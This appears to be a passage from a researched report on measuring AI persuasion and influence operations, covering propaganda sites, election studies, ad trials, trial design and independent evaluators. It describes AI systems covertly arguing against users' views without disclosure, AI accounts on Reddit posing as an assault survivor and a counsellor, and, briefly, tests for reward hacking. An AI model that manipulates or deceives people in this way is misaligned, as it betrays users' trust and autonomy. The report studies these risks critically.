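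Category 6 comes closest to a behavioural outcome, but it also includes any campaign that calls for violence, even if nobody obeys. A policy response that follows a campaign may also have other causes. OpenAI banned accounts, probably Chinese, that had posted comments blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity prices. If Americans later voted to restrict data centres, their electricity bills alone might explain the vote.

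A campaign can also have an effect without spreading. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that aim to go viral but has limits with other kinds. A forged document that persuades one minister could matter more than a video with a million views. OpenAI faced this problem when it assessed an operation that used a supposed news outlet called Focus Lens News. OpenAI rated the public part at the low end of Category 2, but had too little evidence to assess the covert part, which included attempts to deceive individuals.

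Even a campaign's spread can be hard to judge. In October 2024 OpenAI put a campaign it called Stop News in Category 3, largely because the campaign seemed to have partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) revisited the campaign and reported that the main X account of Newstop Africa, one of its brands, had 172 followers, and that none of the account's posts appeared to have had more than four retweets. The campaign's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or the media had cited them.

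The ratings have risen since OpenAI began publishing them. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five cases, published in May 2024, scored above 2. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators to produce more but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. The 2026 campaigns partly solved it by old-fashioned means, such as pitching articles to editors. Some operators who use AI now reach mainstream audiences, but OpenAI's reports can't show how common this is because they cover only campaigns that use its models and that it catches.

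### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on what AI adds to a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites, such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. Then it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, dated the change to 20 September because the site then started publishing text that matched nothing else online. The site's operators also forgot to delete some of the model's notes, including a notice that GPT-3 had generated the article.

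Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. They chose that period because output had dropped sharply in the last two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. They acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as the number of staff.

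The researchers also tested whether the AI articles were less persuasive than the earlier ones. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to 880 Americans, and asked how far people agreed with each article's main point. Articles from both periods raised agreement. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the website about equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

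The survey used only ten articles from each period, so its results could depend a good deal on which articles were chosen. The site had also changed its sources, so the survey compared AI rewrites of some outlets with human writing from others. Still, AI probably let the site produce much more without an obvious loss of quality.

That doesn't mean the site persuaded 2.4 times as many people. Survey participants read the articles because the researchers asked them to, and Wack and colleagues had no count of how many people read them on the site. If the extra articles only gave the same readers more to choose from, they may have added very little. In Project Revere, doubling the number of leaflets came nowhere near doubling the number of people who knew the message.

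Some DC Weekly stories did spread widely. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. That puts the story in at least Category 5 on Nimmo's scale. Congress was debating aid to Ukraine, and its votes are public, so researchers could use them to measure behaviour. But members who repeated the story may have already opposed the aid, in which case it gave them an argument without changing their votes.

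### Who saw Russia's tweets in 2016

For an older campaign, which people ran without modern chatbots, researchers have had more success in linking exposure to voting. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation close to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds.

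They estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the Russian posts, but 1% of the users surveyed accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, an average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical user had none in a given week. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

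Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views or votes. They compared each person's preferred candidate in April with the vote that person later reported. They estimated the effect of the observed exposure at 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

The upper end of that interval is a shift of 0.78 points among Twitter users, who were about 21% of adults. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else and were spread evenly across the country, that shift would have moved the overall margin by about 0.3 points, less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, the state that tipped the election to him.

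The study is stronger evidence against a large effect on the average Twitter user than against an effect on particular people. The heavily exposed one per cent of its 1,496 participants amounts to only about 15 people, and fewer still were also undecided. The posts were not randomly assigned, and Eady and colleagues stress that their estimates may not be causal. They studied only Twitter, so the result doesn't cover Facebook or the effects of hacked material.

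Their findings still suggest a limit on what such a campaign can gain from cheaper writing. Most exposure came from ordinary users retweeting the Russian accounts, so who saw a post depended on whom people followed. Using AI to write ten times as many posts might mainly have reached the same committed Republicans more often.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A campaign could avoid having to find an audience by working through an assistant that people already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an ordinary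 chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a two-way policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 pp |

This is the kind of control group that Eady and colleagues lacked. The covert effect is so small that it could easily be zero. If the three groups were the same size, the usual margin of error for a simple comparison would be about 0.09 standard deviations, or 4 percentage points on the policy question. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. Either way, chance can't explain the gap between covert argument and open conversation. The open conversation had about 11 times the effect in standard deviations and 21 times in percentage points, but chance makes any exact ratio unreliable.

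The small average could mean that covert argument doesn't work, or that it seldom took place. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy came up for only one participant in ten. An average of 0.034 across the whole group would then mean an effect of 0.34 on the people who heard the argument, almost as large as that of the open conversation. The average is the right figure for predicting the effect of such a chatbot in ordinary use, because people talk about economic policy only when they feel like it. But to judge how persuasive a hidden argument is once someone hears it, an analyst needs to know how often the subject came up.

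The timing probably also favours the open conversation in this comparison. It took place after the eight weeks, so people had little time to forget it before they answered, whereas some of the covert arguments may have been weeks old. In the 2024 election experiments, only about a third of the effect remained after a month.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a fair conclusion about changing people's minds on an economic policy, but it applies less clearly to subjects on which people constantly ask for advice, such as what to buy or whether to see a doctor. An assistant could also bring up a subject unprompted, though users would then be more likely to notice.

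Both effects are changes in what people said about a policy, so they are weak evidence about behaviour. The petition conversations had affected signing mainly among people who already agreed, but the covert chatbot had the harder task of arguing against people's existing views. A chatbot that spent eight weeks encouraging people to act on views they already held might change their behaviour more, but this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

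### Will anyone talk to a persuasive chatbot?

People who doubt that AI persuasion will matter much usually accept that it works in studies, but they argue that hardly anyone will give a persuasive chatbot ten minutes of attention without being paid. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), reports second-hand that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI, a similarly low share.

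People also seem to dislike being persuaded. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that British people were less willing to take part in political outreach when it aimed to persuade them, and felt it threatened their freedom more. The fall in willingness among Americans was not statistically significant, but it was nearly as large (0.18 points, against 0.23 in Britain), so there is little reason to think the two countries differ.

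Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is much weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans spending about 90% of that, and Democrats then beat their polls by about four points in key races. He infers that the advertisements didn't work, but Republicans might have lost by more without them. The results are also little evidence about whether conversations with AI persuade people, since the campaigns used AI to make advertisements. He also calls AI influence operations ineffective based on OpenAI's ratings from 2024, although its ratings of 4 and 5 had come out the month before.

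On the other side, the Huxiu commentary raises the possibility that AI assistants will become the single gateway through which people search, shop and follow politics. A small effect in each conversation could then add up to a great deal of power for whoever runs the assistant. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, partly agrees with both sides. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), he thinks it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot, but has little doubt that chatbots will become increasingly important in political campaigns.

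### The price of a persuaded voter

Falling costs are the other reason to take AI persuasion seriously. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaign methods, counting both the cost of getting a message to someone and the chance that the person accepts it. Simon reports that the study estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

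Here "persuaded" refers to what people said. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, participants in the experiments talked about an immigration policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. They rated their agreement with the policy immediately afterwards and again five weeks later. Changing an actual vote could cost far more, since many people who change their minds about one policy still vote for the same party.

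The estimate also depends heavily on what a campaign pays for attention. In its simplest form, the cost per persuaded voter is the cost of each conversation divided by the share of people it persuades. Suppose it costs $5 to get someone to talk and 10 cents to run the chatbot, and one person in ten changes their mind. Each persuaded voter then costs $51. Making the chatbot free to run would lower that only to $50, while making it twice as persuasive would lower it to $25.50. So cheaper AI reduces the cost per persuaded voter much less than more persuasive AI does, at least while attention is expensive.

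AI has become more persuasive since that estimate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments (N = 19,145) and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If the price of attention hasn't changed, chatbots should now cost less per persuaded voter than in the 2025 estimate.

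But a campaign with a low cost per persuaded voter may still persuade few voters. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people at 3 cents each and gets the response Tadepalli describes. About 1,700 people reply, and about 255 of them (15%) have a long conversation. If those conversations move people as much as the open one did in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the campaign persuades about 54 people, at $56 each. That price is reasonable, but only about one in 1,900 of the people contacted has been persuaded. Sending the same people more texts would probably annoy them before it persuaded many others.

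The company that runs an assistant doesn't face this limit, because its users have already chosen to talk to it. If covert argument moves opinion by 1 percentage point, an assistant with 100,000 users would persuade about 1,000 of them, almost 19 times as many as the texts. The openly persuasive chatbot has a far larger effect on each person who talks to it, but the covert one might persuade more people in total. This estimate assumes that the covert effect is real, though it may be zero, and that nobody would notice the assistant trying to persuade all its users for eight weeks.

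## How AI persuasion could be measured in ordinary use

A company that runs an AI assistant can read millions of conversations and still not know whether they changed anyone's behaviour. Online advertisers have faced the same problem for years. Unlike the armies that dropped leaflets, advertising researchers have run randomised trials and then checked whether cheaper methods would have given the same results.

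### What the Facebook trials showed

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 trials that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial lasted 30 days and had about 7.3 million people in its test and control groups. Many trials measured several actions, such as viewing a web page, adding an item to an online basket and buying it.

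The researchers then ignored the control groups, as an advertiser without one would have to do. Among the people Facebook had made eligible to see an ad, they compared those who saw it with those who did not. They used more than 5,000 facts about each person, including age, interests and past purchases, to make the two sets of people comparable. One of their methods, matching, compares people who were about equally likely to see the ad. The other, double machine learning, predicts who will see the ad and who will buy, then measures how the errors in the two predictions are related.

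The table gives the median lift, where lift is the proportional increase over what the same people would have done without the ad. A 5% lift would raise the share of people who buy from 2% to 2.1%.

| Act | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Added an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Bought something | 5% | 24% | 64% |

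Without randomisation, the median estimate for purchases was about 5 times too high with the better method and 13 times too high with the other. An earlier, smaller study of 15 Facebook trials, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), also found large errors. In half of the trials, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method the researchers used.

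The estimates were too high because Facebook tends to show an ad to people it expects to respond, and many of them would have bought the product anyway. An auction decides which ad appears each time, and Facebook doesn't keep all the data that go into it, so adjusting for even 5,000 facts about each person couldn't correct for this selection. The Army's analysts in Korea similarly compared prisoners who had seen leaflets with prisoners who hadn't, and they knew far less about each man.

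The trials came only from advertisers who chose to run one, so the lifts may not be typical of all advertising. One of the researchers also worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta. But the main finding is that advertisers who skip the control group will probably think their ads work much better than they do, and a company that sells ads has little to gain from that finding.

An AI company would have the same problem if it compared users who had discussed an election with its chatbot and users who hadn't. People who ask about candidates may be more eager to vote than other people, or less certain whom to vote for. The company couldn't tell from its logs, which record what people asked but not why they asked it.

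### How many people a trial needs

Randomisation removes this bias, but a small effect can still disappear among chance differences between the groups. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate Americans chose in a general election was zero. They did find some effects when campaigns contacted voters early and measured the result at once, but these faded. (Kalla later worked on the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot.)

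A conversation with an AI may well do more than a knock on the door. Even so, anyone planning a trial in ordinary use should be ready for an effect nearer 1 percentage point than the 21 points that one openly persuasive conversation produced. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the control group who act, and p₂ is the share of the treatment group who do. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 50% to 51%, n is 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 people per group.

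This assumes that everyone in the treatment group has the conversation. If only one in ten does, a 1-point effect on those people moves the whole group by 0.1 points. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people, about 3.9 million per group.

Small trials can therefore be falsely reassuring. If a trial has 5,000 people per group and one in ten has the conversation, it would probably miss any effect on those people smaller than about 20 points. A company that hoped to find no effect could get that result honestly by running a trial of this size.

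Spending is harder to study than voting because the amounts people spend vary so much. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 trials by American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. A retailer could easily fail to tell a campaign that lost half its cost from one that made a 50% profit.

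They found that the standard deviation of individual sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose shoppers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and an ad that costs 20 cents per person has to bring in an extra 40 cents of sales per person to break even. By the equivalent formula for averages, the retailer would need about 980,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of telling an ad that breaks even from one that sells nothing. Researchers studying whether chatbots affect large donations would face the same difficulty, which the British experiments avoided by capping donations.

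The most useful way to shrink the trial is to assign people later. If the company assigns users to one version of the chatbot or another only when they raise the subject, everyone in the trial has the relevant conversation and 39,000 per group is enough. If one user in ten raises it, the company would need about 780,000 users to find those people, instead of 7.8 million. Adjusting for past behaviour also helps, and would cut the 39,000 to about 27,000 if people's voting history explained 30% of the variation in turnout.

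### Designs for chatbots already in use

Google DeepMind's participants talked to Gemini because a study required it. Researchers could use four other designs with people who would talk to a chatbot anyway, or who start because someone offers them one.

| Design | What it estimates | Main threat | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold a feature at random | The effect of offering that feature to existing users | People without it turn to another chatbot | The company |
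| Encourage random people to use a chatbot | The effect on those who use it because of the encouragement | The encouragement itself changes what they do | The researchers, though they need usage data from the company or the users |
| Use staggered releases or outages | The effect of availability in those places or hours | Something else changes at the same time | Dates are often public, but the company has the usage data |
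| Link consenting users to later records | A correlation, unless combined with random assignment | Those who use the chatbot most were already different | The company has the chats and other bodies have the records |

The simplest design for a company is to withhold a new feature from some users at random. Suppose it is about to let its assistant remember users' political views. If it leaves the feature off for a random tenth of users, any later difference between them and the rest must come from the feature or from chance. This design is also the easiest to justify, because nobody gets anything they wouldn't have got without the trial. A company could also test a safeguard this way, for instance by giving half its users an assistant that always raises the other side of a political question.

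The trial would compare two versions of one assistant, so it couldn't show what would happen if people had no AI. If users without the feature get something similar from a rival, the effect will look smaller than it is. The company can see only what happens on its own service, which may include a purchase but not a vote.

Outside researchers who don't control a chatbot can still measure its effect by encouraging a random group of people to use it. Suppose they offer free access to a random half of 300,000 volunteers before an election. In the group with the offer, 30% ask the chatbot about the election and 61% vote. In the other group, 20% ask and 60.5% vote. The offer raises turnout by 0.5 percentage points and the share who ask by 10, so the estimated effect on people who asked because of the offer is 0.5 / 0.10, or 5 percentage points. (This division is the first half of the persuasion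 rate formula.) Even with an effect that large, the researchers need about 150,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The estimate does not apply to the 20% who would have asked the chatbot anyway, and they may include the people who rely on it most. It is also valid only if the offer affects voting solely through the chatbot. An email that mentioned the election could itself remind people to vote, so the researchers should offer the chatbot for general use.

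Staggered releases allow the same kind of comparison as the hills that blocked radio signals in Rwanda, except that a company chooses where to launch first. In an invented example, 40 of every 10,000 people join a political party each month in regions about to get a new assistant, and 38 do in regions that must wait. After the launch, the figures are 46 and 42. The rate rose by 6 in the first regions and by 4 in the others, so the assistant's estimated effect is 2 more people joining per 10,000 each month. This estimate is right only if both sets of regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would be misleading if the company had launched first where interest in politics was growing faster.

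An outage is useful for measuring a chatbot's effect on things people do on the spot, like signing a petition or giving to an appeal. It is of little use for studying a vote several weeks later, because people can ask their questions the next day. Its timing also may not be random. If a chatbot fails because a dramatic news story has sent many people to it at once, the same story may also be driving the donations.

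Linked records can show what people did after they closed the chat, which most AI experiments don't measure. In the United States, public records show who voted, though not for whom. By themselves, the records would repeat the Facebook problem, since people who ask a chatbot where their polling station is were probably going to vote anyway. They are much more useful when users have been randomly assigned to one of two versions of the chatbot. Users should consent before they are assigned, because one version might otherwise leave more people willing to share their records than the other. To protect users' privacy, a third party could match the records and return only the totals for each group.

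### The experiment on Reddit

Without asking for consent, researchers at the University of Zurich tried a more direct method on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they reviewed AI-written replies for harmful content and then posted them from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. Some accounts had invented backgrounds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

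On this forum, the person who posted an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changed or seriously challenged it. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. Coverage such as PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* spread the claim that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans.

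The setting was much closer to ordinary use than a paid survey, because people had chosen the subject themselves and nobody rewarded them for reading the replies. But a delta is only a statement about an opinion, and the person making it had asked to hear the other side. The comparison with humans is also doubtful. Ordinary members choose which posts to answer, and they may only want to ask a question or make a joke, so they aren't a control group for an account designed to persuade. A person who gave a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may also have been persuaded by experience the AI had made up, so the number of deltas can't show how well the same argument would have done if the account had been labelled honestly.

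The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they said that people hadn't come there to debate with AI or to be experimented on, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum without using unwitting subjects. Reddit's top lawyer called the study "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The university also promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

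The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They had a point about its importance, since old posts can show which arguments people found convincing, but not how a person reacts to a new reply from an AI. That doesn't excuse having an AI pose as an assault survivor to people who might have been assaulted themselves. The secrecy also ruined the study as evidence, because the results weren't published and other researchers can't check them.

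A better version of the Zurich experiment would have asked forum members to join a study in which some replies might come from AI, and explained everything at the end. Volunteers might be more suspicious than usual, which would probably make the AI look less persuasive than it is. Their suspicion might fade over several weeks, and researchers could measure its effect by telling a random half of them more about the study than the other half. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025), in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend open experiments like this one. It would be a pity if the scandal left only AI companies willing to run trials on real users.

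### Who judges the results

An AI company that tests its own assistant has a stake in the result, as Blankenhorn, McClure and Noll had in theirs. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outsiders examine their work more closely.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. This is an improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked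 their review altogether under their earlier terms, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic can still insist on redactions, sometimes extensive ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. The assessment was about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not about persuasion.

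OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four groups. Their first assessments focus on safeguards and on whether models behave as intended, during training and use inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects, all concerning models that might undermine human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

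The review that comes closest to persuasion is by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). The review could show whether OpenAI's tests catch a model that manipulates, which falls under what Google DeepMind calls propensity. It isn't designed to measure what DeepMind calls efficacy, which is whether any user believed or did something different as a result. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, can ask for redactions and doesn't let it publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

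None of the assessments OpenAI has announced would measure how its models affect users' behaviour, and METR hasn't measured such effects in its published work at Anthropic either. METR's access there may be broad enough to do so.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the groups in OpenAI's programme seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Both kinds of access would help an evaluator who suspects that staff know about a problem. But OpenAI's employees are unlikely to know whether ChatGPT changes how people vote. To find out, an evaluator needs to be able to assign users at random and learn what they did afterwards.

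OpenAI's principles for outside assessors could accommodate such a trial. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. It could claim, for example, that a new version of its assistant changes users' turnout by less than half a percentage point compared with the old one. If there is really no difference and about half of users vote, a trial with 210,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a half-point change in either direction. An outside evaluator should draw the groups, fix the analysis in advance and receive the turnout records directly, so that the company can't see the results before deciding whether to make them public.
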